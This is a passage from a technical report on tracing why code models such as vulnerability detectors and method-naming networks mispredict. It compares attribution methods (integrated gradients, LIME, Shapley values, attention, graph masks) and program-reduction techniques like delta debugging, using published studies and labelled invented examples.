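A raised both logits equally and had no effect on the decision, while B lowered the "buggy" logit and caused the error. Using the "non-buggy" logit alone as the target would make A look important and B irrelevant, but the contrast score Δ identifies B. Probability would also identify B here, but it is a poor measure when the model is confident. With two classes, a fall in Δ from 6 to 4 removes a third of the wrong answer's lead but lowers its probability only from 0.998 to 0.982. Attribution methods, which divide a score among the parts of the input, can therefore use Δ as their target.

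The engineer should record the size of Δ as well as its sign. Tan and colleagues kept only cases with a difference above 1, where the wrong token is at least 2.7 times as likely as the correct one. They note that changing numerical precision alone can shift the difference by about 0.5. By that standard, the invented difference of 0.8 would be too small to rely on.

If a detector outputs a single probability p of "vulnerable", Δ is ln(p / (1 − p)) for a false positive and the negative of that for a false negative. How far the wrong answer is ahead also depends on the detector's threshold. If a detector flags everything above 0.2, a sound function with p = 0.3 is a false positive even though Δ is −0.85. The log-odds at the threshold are ln(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.39, so the wrong answer is ahead by 0.54 relative to the threshold.

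### Different errors, different questions

For a false negative, the question is why the model scored "non-vulnerable" higher although the defect was in the input. The engineer knows which line should have mattered, and can check whether it raised the "vulnerable" score at all or whether something else outweighed it. A false positive has no faulty line, so the question is which part of the sound code raised that score, and whether the model failed to account for a check that makes the code safe. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), which classifies 5,896 false positives, lists missing context from other functions as a major cause, so the earlier check on the input is especially important for these errors.

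In variable misuse, the two candidate variables provide the contrast, such as `clazz` rather than `first` in the RavenDB test. Method names are harder because several may be acceptable. If a model names an array-reversing method `copyArray`, the engineer can compare that name with the highest-scoring acceptable name, perhaps `reverse` or `reverseArray`. If no acceptable name is in the model's vocabulary, there is no logit to compare and the cause is already clear. With types, the contrast should match the mistake. "Why `int` rather than `float`?" is about how the code uses fractions, while "why `int` rather than `string`?" is mostly about whether the code does arithmetic.

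Explaining an error in generated code starts with finding the token where the program went wrong. Tan and colleagues also required that replacing this token would put the program back on a correct path. They found a clean pair of tokens to compare in only 19.6 percent of 270 failures by a small model on EvalPlus, a coding benchmark.

### Whether to go on

| What the checks found | Is tracing the model still worthwhile? |
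|---|---|
| The error appears only in some runs | Only if it is frequent; record Δ across runs first |
| The relevant line never reached the model | No; repair the input and run the model again |
| The label is wrong and the prediction is right | No; correct the label |
| The input can't decide the case | Only to learn which answer the model defaults to, and why |
| A training copy has the opposite label | Not yet; correct the copy and retrain |
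| The error recurs on a complete, correctly labelled input, with Δ above 1 | Yes |

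## Scoring tokens, lines and graph nodes by influence

An attribution method can divide a misprediction's contrast score Δ among the program's tokens, lines, or graph nodes and edges. Parts with positive scores pushed the model toward the error, and parts with negative scores pushed it toward the correct answer. Two methods can give the same line very different scores, mostly because they compare the program with different alternatives.

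### Gradients and integrated gradients

The scores that take the least compute come from the gradient, which measures how fast Δ changes when one number in the input changes slightly. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding up the products gives the token's score.

Gradients give no credit to a feature whose effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though f would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, if one dangerous call has already pushed a detector's score close to its maximum, slightly changing that call could barely change the score.

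Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path to the real input x from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in f. The scores always add up in this way:

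Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

This property, called completeness, also lets the engineer check the calculation. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring it within 5 percent. If the scores don't add up to the expected total, the engineer needs more steps. The method is linear, so the scores for Δ are the scores for the wrong logit minus the scores for the correct one.

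Choosing the baseline is harder. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of zeros, and a row of padding tokens is another common choice. They also advise using a baseline with an output near zero. A vulnerability detector may not have one, since it probably classifies an empty program as non-vulnerable with some confidence. Suppose Δ is 3.0 for the baseline and 1.2 for a missed overflow. The scores add up to −1.8, so the code as a whole moved the model towards the correct answer, but not far enough. An engineer who looks only at the positive scores won't notice this.

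The baseline also determines which features can get credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With (1, 0), x₁ gets nothing and x₂ gets 1, because only x₂ changes along the path from the baseline to the point. Both answers are correct for their baselines. In the running example, a blank baseline divides the credit among all five lines. If the baseline blanks out only `a = 43;`, that line gets all of it.

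### Removing statements: LIME and Shapley values

Users of a commercial model usually can't compute its gradients, but they can still use LIME and Shapley values, which need only the model's scores on altered copies of the input. The next table gives Δ for every combination of three statements from the running example. The array declaration and the `return` stay in every copy. Removing a statement here means deleting its nodes and edges from the graph, so the remaining code doesn't have to compile. The values are invented, but the signs in the fifth and last rows match the network's two published predictions.

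| Statements kept | Δ (positive means "non-buggy") |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 3.0 |
| `int a = 93;` | 3.0 |
| `arr[a] = 'X';` | 1.8 |
| `a = 43;` | 3.6 |
| `int a = 93;` and `arr[a] = 'X';` | −1.8 |
| `int a = 93;` and `a = 43;` | 3.6 |
| `arr[a] = 'X';` and `a = 43;` | 2.4 |
| All three | 1.2 |

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple linear model to results like these. Let zᵢ be 1 if statement i is present and 0 if it is missing. The linear model is

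g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + φ₃z₃

and LIME chooses the φ values that make the squared differences between g and Δ as small as possible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each φ after φ₀ is the score of one statement. For longer programs, LIME uses a random sample of copies, so its scores can vary from run to run.

The scores depend heavily on how quickly the weights fall off. With equal weights for all eight copies, the scores are −1.2 for `int a = 93;`, −2.4 for the write and +1.2 for `a = 43;`. The resulting fit is poor where it matters most. It predicts a Δ of −0.3 without `a = 43;`, when the true value is −1.8. If nearly all the weight goes to the full program and the three copies that each lack one statement, the fit for those four is exact and `a = 43;` scores +3.0. But Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a narrow neighbourhood is also risky, because the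 code model's output may be flat throughout it.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To calculate them for a program, add the statements one at a time in a random order, record how much each one changes Δ, and average over all orders. For d statements, with v(S) as the value of Δ when only the set S is present, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

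With three statements, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. The score of `a = 43;` is then

(3.6 − 3.0)/3 + (3.6 − 3.0)/6 + (2.4 − 1.8)/6 + (1.2 − (−1.8))/3 = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.4

The same calculation gives −1.0 for `int a = 93;` and −2.2 for the write. The three scores add up to −1.8, which is 1.2 for the full program minus 3.0 for the copy with none of the statements.

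| Statement | Removed on its own | Shapley value | LIME, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| `int a = 93;` | −1.2 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| `arr[a] = 'X';` | −2.4 | −2.2 | −2.4 |
| `a = 43;` | +3.0 | +1.4 | +1.2 |

The added line has the largest score only in the first column. It matters most when the other two statements are both present, and the other methods average that case with cases in which it hardly matters. The first column is therefore the best starting point for an engineer who wants to know what changed this prediction. However, removing one statement at a time fails when two statements have the same effect. If the program contained `a = 43;` twice, removing either copy might change nothing, in which case both would score zero. Shapley values would divide the credit between them.

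Shapley values can also help test a suspected rule, because statements with interchangeable effects always get equal scores. If the network followed rule 3 and merely treated longer programs as safe, all three statements would have the same score. The invented scores are far from equal, so they would count against that rule.

The main drawback is that exact Shapley values require 2ᵈ runs of the model, or about a million for 20 statements. Sarpong and Commey consider them generally infeasible beyond that size. Software can instead estimate the values by sampling random orders or by using KernelSHAP, a regression like LIME's with weights chosen so that the full set of copies would give the exact Shapley values. All these methods also run the model on strange inputs. The copy that keeps only `a = 43;` assigns to an undeclared variable, and the network has probably never trained on such a program.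 Its output there may be a poor guide to how it handles normal code.

These differences also appear beyond small examples. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Finding out which explanation is faithful to the model requires separate tests.

### Attention weights

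LineVul has its own way of ranking lines, which uses the model's attention weights. For each token, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) calculates how much to draw on every other token:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q contains a list of numbers for each token, called its query, and K contains another, called its key. The length of a key is d. Each row of the table A adds up to one. CodeBERT, the pre-trained model inside LineVul, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it produces 144 of these tables for every input. LineVul adds up the attention that each token receives in the first layer.

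Attention weights are available after a single run, but they are weaker evidence than the other scores. They are never negative and don't refer to a particular answer, so they can't show whether a token raised or lowered Δ. A high weight means the model drew heavily on a token at one step, but later layers may have made little use of the result. Information also takes other routes through the network. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point about older recurrent networks, and transformers too have a direct path around each attention step.

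Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, add that code syntax and token position can bias the weights. In several detectors they tested, the first layer usually matched the known faulty lines better than the last layer did. But choosing the layer with the most plausible highlights doesn't give a good reason to believe them.

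### From token scores to line scores

Developers read lines, so most tools combine the token scores of each line. How they combine them can reverse the ranking, as these invented scores show:

| Line | Token scores | Sum | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logging call with 20 tokens | 0.05 each | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| `a = 43;` | 0.8 for `43`, 0 for the other three | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
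| `}` | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The logging call ranks first by sum, the closing brace by average, and `a = 43;` by largest token. Summing favours long lines and long variable names, because the tokenizer splits those names into several tokens. Averaging favours very short lines. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, the sum is the natural choice because it preserves the total, but positive and negative scores can cancel. A line with one token at +0.9 and another at −0.9 scores zero even though both tokens mattered, so checking the token scores is useful before dismissing such a line.

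Line breaks also affect the scores. *UntrustVul* shows a function that LineVul correctly flagged with 99 percent confidence. The fault is on line 7, which opens a file without checking whether the name leads somewhere unintended, and that line received 8 percent of the attention. A logging call in the other branch of the `if` is split across two lines, which received 18 and 27 percent, so the call would have 45 percent if the tool scored whole statements. Length doesn't explain the whole gap, since the line with 27 percent is about as long as line 7.

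### Masks over a program graph

A graph network needs an explanation in terms of nodes and edges. Gradients suit edges poorly because an edge is either present or absent, and a slight change to it has no clear meaning. An edge may also matter only in combination with others. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph that is enough to produce the prediction. Formally, they maximise the mutual information between the prediction Y and the subgraph G′:

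MI(Y, G′) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G′)

H measures uncertainty. The first term is constant once training has finished, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the prediction. There are far too many subgraphs to try them all. GNNExplainer instead learns a mask M with one number per edge and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

−log P(Y = y | A ⊙ σ(M)) + size penalty + entropy penalty

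Here A is the table of edges, σ turns each mask value into a weight between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each edge by its weight. The first part is small if the model still predicts y from the weighted graph. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) describes the two penalties in popular versions of the software, one that reduces the number of edges and one that pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. After the search, the software drops edges with low weights. A second mask can select node features in the same way. The search may stop at a local optimum, so it is worth repeating from several starting points.

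Ying and colleagues note that y can be either the predicted label or the true one. This choice is especially useful for a misprediction, where the two differ. In the running example, a search with "non-buggy" would return edges sufficient to sustain the error. A search with "buggy" would look for a part of the graph that the network classifies correctly. Because the edge mask leaves every node in place, the second search could also help with a question from the start of this report: whether the new assignment changed the numbers in the write's own node or outweighed them. If cutting the edges between the two statements restored "buggy", the first explanation would be more likely.

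*Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2021) applied GNNExplainer to code. Its tool, IVDetect, represents a function as a program dependence graph, in which each node is a statement and each edge is a data or control dependency. A graph network classifies the function, GNNExplainer learns the edge mask, and the tool returns the statements in the remaining subgraph. For a Linux driver function of about 30 lines, it returned eight lines, including both vulnerable ones.

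Li and colleagues tested the explanations on functions from BigVul that IVDetect had correctly flagged. An explanation counted as correct if it contained at least one statement that the repair changed, or one that depended on a statement the repair added. When explanations contained five statements, GNNExplainer was correct 67 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for both attention and gradients. With one statement, it was correct only 5 percent of the time. Li and colleagues write that they used the repaired statements of 80 percent of these functions to train the explanation step. Some of the 67 percent may therefore reflect training to find repaired code rather than what the detector relied on.

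A subgraph that is enough for a prediction can still contain a lot of irrelevant code. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) observes that GNNExplainer's objective captures only sufficiency. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Coca*, add a test of necessity: the selected part must produce the prediction by itself, and the rest of the graph must fail to produce it. Their objective is

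size of the masks + α × L₁ + (1 − α) × L₂

With two classes, L₁ is zero once the selected part gives the predicted label a probability of at least 0.75. L₂ is zero once the rest of the graph gives that label a probability of at most 0.25. α is set to 0.5, which weights the two tests equally.

Coca also retrains the detector before explaining it. It adds rewritten programs that behave the same as the originals to the training data, for example with variables renamed or a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop, and the network learns to represent both versions similarly. Cao and colleagues tested the explanations on D2A, a dataset with annotated paths to each vulnerability. For the detector ReVeal, retraining raised the average overlap between explanation and path from 34 to 45 percent. IVDetect reached 17 percent, but it used a different detector and could return only five statements.

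Coca's retraining is a problem for anyone tracing a particular error, because it produces a different model that may no longer make the mistake, or may make it for another reason. Using only Coca's explanation step avoids this problem by leaving the detector unchanged.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Runs per explanation | What replaces missing code |
|---|---|---|---|
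| Attention | Internal weights | 1 | Nothing |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 | A baseline embedding |
| LIME | Scores only | One per sampled copy | A gap or a filler token |
| Exact Shapley values | Scores only | 2ᵈ for d parts | A gap or a filler token |
| GNNExplainer, Coca | Gradients | One per training step of the mask | Edges with weights near 0 |

For methods that remove parts of the code, the unit removed largely determines how many model runs are needed. A function with 400 tokens may have only 30 statements, and removing each statement once takes 31 runs, including one for the full program. With larger units, a parser can also still read more of the altered copies. An engineer can start with statements and then score the tokens inside the two or three that matter. Graph masks can also take a long time to compute. Li and colleagues needed about nine days to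 explain every function in their largest dataset, or roughly four seconds per function.

### What attribution has found in vulnerability detectors

If a detector follows the intended rule, the lines that most influence its prediction should usually include the defect. Several studies have measured this localization agreement, almost always on correct predictions, to check whether the detector relied on the right part of the code.

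Al Debeyan and colleagues computed integrated gradients for the 937 vulnerable BigVul functions that LineVul had correctly flagged. They summed the token scores in each line and counted the line as contributing if its total was above zero. By this measure, 62 percent of the vulnerable lines contributed. They conclude that the predictions weren't based on the vulnerable lines in the other 38 percent of cases, but these are percentages of lines, not predictions. If a function has three vulnerable lines and only one has a positive score, LineVul could still have flagged the function because of that line. However, the threshold is lenient, since about half of all lines would pass it if the signs were random.

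At least one comment had a positive score in 39 percent of the correctly flagged functions, even though comments don't affect what a program does. After the team removed comments and added repaired versions of vulnerable functions as negative examples, LineVul's F1 score rose from 92 to 96 percent and the share of contributing vulnerable lines from 62 to 68 percent. The cleaning also removed about 3,000 vulnerable functions that differed from their repaired versions only in comments, so part of the gain may come from an easier test set.

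Pintore and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold. Their metric, Detection Alignment, rescales each line's score r to between 0 and 1 and compares it with g, which is 1 for a vulnerable line and 0 for any other:

DA = Σ min(r, g) / Σ max(r, g)

Both sums cover all the lines of a function. A perfect explanation scores 1, and a vulnerable function that the detector misses scores 0. The team trained three transformer detectors on each of three datasets and tested them all on BigVul functions. These are four of the results:

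| Training data | Detector | F1 | DA, first-layer attention | DA, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.078 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.138 |

The detectors trained on Devign almost completely fail on BigVul, yet their alignment is slightly better than that of the detectors with F1 scores above 0.9. The high scores on BigVul therefore don't seem to come from being better at finding the changed lines.

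An explanation can rank lines well and still have a low DA. Suppose a function has 20 lines, the single vulnerable line scores 1 and every other line scores 0.3. The explanation ranks the right line first by a wide margin, but DA is only 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 0.15. A more useful baseline is an explanation that gives every line a score of 1, for which DA equals the share of vulnerable lines. Al Debeyan and colleagues put the median share in BigVul's vulnerable functions at 7 percent, so the detectors' values of roughly 0.08 to 0.14 are not much better than highlighting everything.

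In one example, a CodeBERT detector trained on Devign correctly flagged a function with an unsafe `strcpy`, but gave high scores to other lines, including a `memcpy`. Pintore and colleagues counted `memcpy` in 766 of Devign's 10,018 vulnerable samples and `strcpy` in only 36, so the detector may have learned a shortcut that associates `memcpy` with vulnerabilities. The case is incomplete without knowing how often `memcpy` appears in the safe samples.

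*UntrustVul* applies a stricter standard to correct predictions. It calls a prediction untrustworthy if the highlighted lines and the vulnerable lines have an overlap of 0.5 or less, where overlap is the number of lines in both sets divided by the number in either. On BigVul, 81 percent of LineVul's correct "vulnerable" predictions met this definition, as did 93 percent of SVulD's, 64 percent of IVDetect's and 80 percent of ReVeal's. The model's confidence did not reliably indicate which predictions were untrustworthy. The percentages include imprecise explanations as well as irrelevant ones, because an explanation that highlights the only vulnerable line and one other line has an overlap of exactly 0.5 and therefore fails.

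The same work includes a tool that looks for untrustworthy predictions when the vulnerable lines are unknown. It checks whether each highlighted line resembles known vulnerable code or leads to a line that does. For LineVul on BigVul, the tool had an F1 score of 0.86, but labelling every prediction untrustworthy would score about 0.90. By a fairer measure, it ranked untrustworthy predictions above trustworthy ones 86 percent of the time.

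All the BigVul results rely on a weak assumption, that the lines a repair changed are the vulnerable ones. The audits described earlier upheld fewer than half of the dataset's "vulnerable" labels, and when a label is wrong, there is no vulnerable line to find. The comments that influenced LineVul are better evidence of a shortcut, because no correct label could depend on a comment.

### Reading the scores of a wrong prediction

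We can learn little about errors from any of these agreement figures, because Li and colleagues and *UntrustVul* leave out missed vulnerabilities and Detection Alignment sets them to zero. High agreement on a missed vulnerability could even be a bad sign if the faulty line pushed the model towards "non-vulnerable".

The meaning of a score's sign depends on the target. When Al Debeyan and colleagues examined the 118 functions that LineVul missed, a positive score meant that a line supported "non-vulnerable". For the correctly flagged functions, it meant that the line supported "vulnerable". With Δ as the target, a positive score always means support for the wrong prediction. The first line to look up is the one that should have determined the prediction, which is the faulty line for a missed vulnerability and usually the check that makes the code safe for a false alarm.

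| Score of that line | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Clearly negative | The line favoured the correct answer, but other code outweighed it |
| Near zero | The model made little use of the line, or its tokens cancelled out |
| Clearly positive | The model treated the line as evidence for the wrong answer |
| No score | The line never reached the model |

In the invented Shapley values for the running example, the write scores −2.2 and `int a = 93;` scores −1.0. Both pushed the prediction towards "buggy", so a network with these scores would have taken the overflow into account. The remaining statement, `a = 43;`, scores +1.4 and pushed the prediction towards the error.

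We can't tell from attention scores whether a line pushed the model toward its prediction or away from it. In another example from Pintore and colleagues, a detector missed a vulnerability on line 4 of a memory-allocation function, and most of the attention was on line 8. Line 8 may have made the function look safe, or it may have been the only line that made it look dangerous.

Even a signed score doesn't show which rule the network learned. The score for `a = 43;` is consistent with rule 1, in which the network compares the index's last value with the array size, and with rule 2, in which any second assignment counts as a fix. Token scores might help distinguish the two, because `43` should get most of the credit under rule 1, which depends on the number, and a score close to zero under rule 2, which doesn't.

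## Shrinking the program to what the prediction needs

An engineer can also find out what a prediction depends on by deleting code as long as the prediction stays the same, then reading what remains. If a detector still predicts "buggy" after the engineer has deleted 90 percent of a function, the deleted code was not necessary for that prediction. The result is a short program instead of a list of scores, so the engineer can compile it, check it for bugs and run the model on it again.

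### Delta debugging

A function with 30 statements has about a billion subsets, far too many to try. Delta debugging finds a small one with much less work. Zeller and Hildebrandt developed it to shrink inputs that crash software (*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, 2002). An earlier version of that paper, Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describes a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser during printing. The algorithm cut the page from 896 lines to one in 57 test runs.

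For a code model, the test is whether the model still gives the same answer. The search then works like this:

1. Split the program into two parts and run the model on each. If one part keeps the prediction, start again with that part alone.
2. Otherwise, delete one part at a time and run the model on the rest. If the rest keeps the prediction, continue with it, using parts of the same size.
3. If nothing has worked, split the program into twice as many parts and test again.
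4. Stop when every part is a single element and no deletion keeps the prediction.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags these eight lines of C, in which `src` points to at least `len` bytes:

```
char buf[16];          // 1
size_t n = len;        // 2
if (n > 16) n = 16;    // 3
calls++;               // 4
log_copy();            // 5
last = n;              // 6
memcpy(buf, src, n);   // 7
log_done();            // 8
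```

Line 3 limits `n` to the size of the buffer, so the copy is safe. The detector is invented, and its rule, which the engineer doesn't know, is to answer "buggy" whenever a program contains both an array declaration and a call to `memcpy`. With lines as the elements, the search goes as follows:

| Lines given to the model | New runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4; 5–8 | 2 | Neither half keeps "buggy" |
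| 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | 4 | No quarter keeps it |
| 3–8; then 1, 2, 5–8 | 2 | The second keeps it, so lines 3 and 4 go |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 1 | Keeps it, so lines 5 and 6 go |
| 1; 2; 7; 8 | 4 | No single line keeps it |
| 2, 7, 8; then 1, 7, 8 | 2 | The second keeps it, so line 2 goes |
| 1, 8; then 1, 7 | 2 | The second keeps it, so line 8 goes |

After 17 runs, only the array declaration and the `memcpy` call remain. This program is 1-minimal, meaning that the model still makes the same prediction, but removing any single remaining element would change it. A 1-minimal program isn't always the smallest possible one. If the test requires code that parses, neither brace of an empty `{ }` can be removed alone, although both could be removed together. The result can also depend on the order of deletions. If the function had called `memcpy` twice, either call would have been enough for the prediction,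 and the search would have kept only one.

In the worst case, n elements take n² + 3n runs. Splitting the program down to single elements takes up to 4n runs if no attempt succeeds along the way. If only the last deletion in each later round succeeds, those rounds take another n² − n. The total is 88 runs for eight lines and 161,200 for a function of 400 tokens. If a single element is enough by itself, the search resembles a binary search and needs at most about 2 log₂ n runs, or fewer than 20 for 400 tokens.

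### Which smaller programs to accept

The first successful deletion in the example removed line 3, the check that made the copy safe. Without that check, the program could overflow, so a perfect detector would also have classified it as "buggy". The two remaining lines therefore don't explain the false alarm, even though they happen to match the detector's rule.

Zeller found a similar problem with crashes. Random input for Flex, a tool that generates text scanners, shrank to 2,121 characters when any crash counted as success, but the shorter input caused a different crash. When the crash had to happen at the same point in the software as the original, 6,749 characters remained.

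In the example, the engineer can avoid the problem by accepting only programs that compile and are still safe. Lines 1, 2, 3 and 7 then remain, and the detector flags the copy despite the correct length check right above it. Lines 2 and 3 remain only because the test requires them, so the engineer shouldn't conclude that the detector used the check.

In 2021 two groups independently adapted delta debugging to code models, but they differed on whether the smaller programs had to be valid. The method from Suneja and colleagues, P2IM (prediction-preserving input minimization), accepts a smaller program only if it compiles and contains either the original bug or no bug at all. They consider it unfair to judge a model on random code when it was trained on valid programs. SIVAND, the tool presented in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and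 Alipour, 2021), gives a model broken code whenever the model accepts it.

| | P2IM | SIVAND |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Vulnerability detection | Method naming, variable misuse |
| Starting point | Correct "vulnerable" predictions | Correct and wrong predictions |
| Elements | Tokens | Tokens or characters |
| Validity of the code | Must compile | Must parse for two of the four models |
| Check for new bugs | Yes | No |
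| Average reduction | 39 to 46 percent | 61 to 94 percent of the removable tokens |

Compilation failures probably explain much of the difference in the last row. On Juliet, the suite of artificial test programs, P2IM could not shrink 534 of the functions that one network had correctly flagged, and 476 of these included Windows headers that could not compile on the team's Linux machines.

Requiring valid code also wastes many tests. For the method-naming models, SIVAND tried about 350 candidates per method, and only about 37 parsed. *AutoDiDact* (2026) lists newer reducers that avoid many invalid candidates, for example by deleting whole branches of the syntax tree or following the language's grammar. AutoDiDact infers the structure from the input, which helps when no grammar is available.

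### Signal-aware recall

Suneja and colleagues used the minimal programs to score vulnerability detectors. They shrank every vulnerable function that a detector had correctly flagged, then checked whether the original bug was still there. TP′ is the number of functions whose minimal program kept the bug and FN′ the number whose minimal program lost it, so TP = TP′ + FN′. With FN as the number of vulnerable functions that the detector missed from the start, the two measures are

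Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Signal-aware recall = TP′ / (TP′ + FN′ + FN)

The denominators are equal, so signal-aware recall can't exceed ordinary recall. The table gives ordinary recall followed by signal-aware recall, in percent:

| Dataset | Image-style network | Sequence network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 95.4 → 58.4 | 95.9 → 59.6 | 99.7 → 62.7 |
| Juliet | 99.9 → 77.0 | 98.6 → 76.0 | 99.9 → 76.8 |
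| GitHub | 54.9 → 46.2 | 61.8 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 60.8 |

In one Juliet function, a loop copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. The image-style network correctly flagged it. It also flagged the minimal version, whose empty loop copies nothing. This false positive shows that the network didn't need the overflow to predict "buggy".

For the graph network on s-bAbI, the overflow remained after shrinking in about 63 percent of the correct detections. On the GitHub data, which contain 6,728 functions from five real projects, the share was 87 percent, even though the network missed far more bugs there. The higher share may overstate how much the network relied on the bugs, because about 13 percent of the correctly flagged GitHub functions never shrank and so still contained their bugs.

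The result also depends on the bug checker. Suneja and colleagues used Infer, a static analyser from Facebook, and fell back on comparing line numbers when Infer's output did not match the recorded bug. The GitHub labels also began as Infer warnings, so the labels and the check can share mistakes.

Suneja and colleagues describe signal-aware recall as an upper bound, because the search may stop at a program that contains the bug when a smaller program without the bug would have kept the prediction. However, the measure can be too low. Suppose a detector predicts "buggy" if a function contains either a real overflow or the word `memcpy`, and a function contains both. The search may delete the overflow first and keep `memcpy`. The detection then counts against the model, although the overflow alone would have been enough for the prediction.

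The three networks' results overlapped much less on real code. Among functions flagged with the bug still in the minimal program, the overlap was 91 percent on s-bAbI, 97 percent on Juliet and 49 percent on GitHub. But the overlap among all correctly flagged GitHub functions was also 49 percent, so the networks already differed in which bugs they caught. The figures don't show that they also relied on different features when they caught the same bug.

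### What remains of a wrong prediction

In SIVAND's best-known example, the method-naming model code2vec correctly named an Android method `onCreate`. The method's body called the parent class's `onCreate` and then a function that sets up the screen. A programmer could have inferred the name from either call, or from the type of the argument. After SIVAND removed almost everything that identified the code as Android, the model's probability for `onCreate` was still 0.98. By the end, the body was just `s.onCreate();`, and the probability was 0.79. The model had only needed to copy a name already in the body.

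The explanation can depend on which elements the reduction deletes. For a method that code2vec correctly named `main`, deleting branches of the syntax tree left an empty method with an argument called `args`. Deleting characters instead left a body that contained a call to `Main`. Either clue was enough for code2vec to predict `main`, so an engineer who ran only one reduction would have missed the other clue.

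The two variable-misuse models needed even less context. SIVAND had to keep every variable, because any of them could be the answer, but on average it removed 94 percent of the other tokens for a recurrent network and 89 percent for a transformer. One Python function passed `mtime` where `name` belonged, before `mtime` had a value. Both models found the error. The recurrent network's minimal program kept mostly the faulty call, while the transformer's kept the later assignment to `mtime`. Both are reasonable clues, but each model used its clue without the rest of the function.

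Rabin and colleagues also shrank programs that the models got wrong, preserving the wrong answer. Programs shrank by 62.9 percent on average across the models when the prediction was correct and by 64.8 percent when it was wrong. These averages probably count all tokens, including the ones SIVAND had to keep, since the variable-misuse figures above are much higher. The models evidently needed about as little code to make a mistake as to get the answer right, so an engineer can't use the size of the minimal program as a sign that a prediction is wrong.

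The averages don't show what the remaining code contained. Two programs can both shrink by 64 percent, one to the decisive call and the other to an irrelevant variable name. The correct and wrong predictions also came from different programs, and for variable misuse the wrong ones were all cases where the model chose the right replacement but put it in the wrong place. To learn how a model errs, someone would have to read the minimal programs and group them by what they have in common.

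### Tokens that change the model's confidence

A deletion can change the probability of a prediction without changing the prediction itself. In the `onCreate` example, the probability fell to 0.46 partway through and then rose to 0.86 as SIVAND deleted more. Rabin, Hussain and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes in *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*, shrinking 1,000 programs for each of seven models. They call deleted tokens distractors if the probability changes by at least 0.1 while the prediction stays the same.

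The word "distractor" is a little misleading, because the definition covers tokens whose deletion changes the probability in either direction. Deleting `throw` and `new` from one method lowered the probability of the predicted name from 0.86 to 0.75, so those tokens had supported the prediction. In another method, deleting the variable name `otherCast` and a dot raised the probability from 0.32 to 0.44, so those tokens were distractors in the ordinary sense.

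At least one such jump occurred in 46 to 55 percent of the programs for two vulnerability detectors, 65 to 75 percent for the method-naming models and about 95 percent for the variable-misuse models. The most common distractors included `if`, `return`, `0`, `1` and the equals sign. These tokens are also among the most common in any program, so the list alone is weak evidence that the models are especially sensitive to them.

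When a prediction is wrong, a distractor, whose deletion makes the model more certain of its answer, may be part of the code that supported the correct answer. The contrast score Δ is a better measure than probability here too, because a deletion can also raise the wrong answer's probability by lowering that of a third answer. Delta debugging often deletes several tokens at once, so the engineer should then delete each token separately to find which one made the model more certain.

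A margin also makes the reduction more reliable. If the test accepts any program for which the wrong answer still scores higher, the search can end on a program where the difference is tiny. Requiring Δ to stay above 1, the threshold from the earlier checks, leaves a slightly larger program but a clear prediction.

### Code that is both sufficient and necessary

A minimal program shows what is enough for a prediction, which can differ from what caused it. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) demonstrates this with a Java method that adds an item to a list and then logs the message "Add item;". A graph-based model, seq-GNN, correctly predicted the method's name, `addItem`. It still predicted `addItem` when the logging call was the only statement in the body. But deleting the logging call from the full method barely changed the probabilities, so the call probably wasn't the reason for the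 original prediction.

Like Coca, WheaCha therefore tests for both sufficiency and necessity. In the example, `mItems.add();` passes both tests because the model predicts `addItem` from that statement alone and `retQueue` when the statement is removed.
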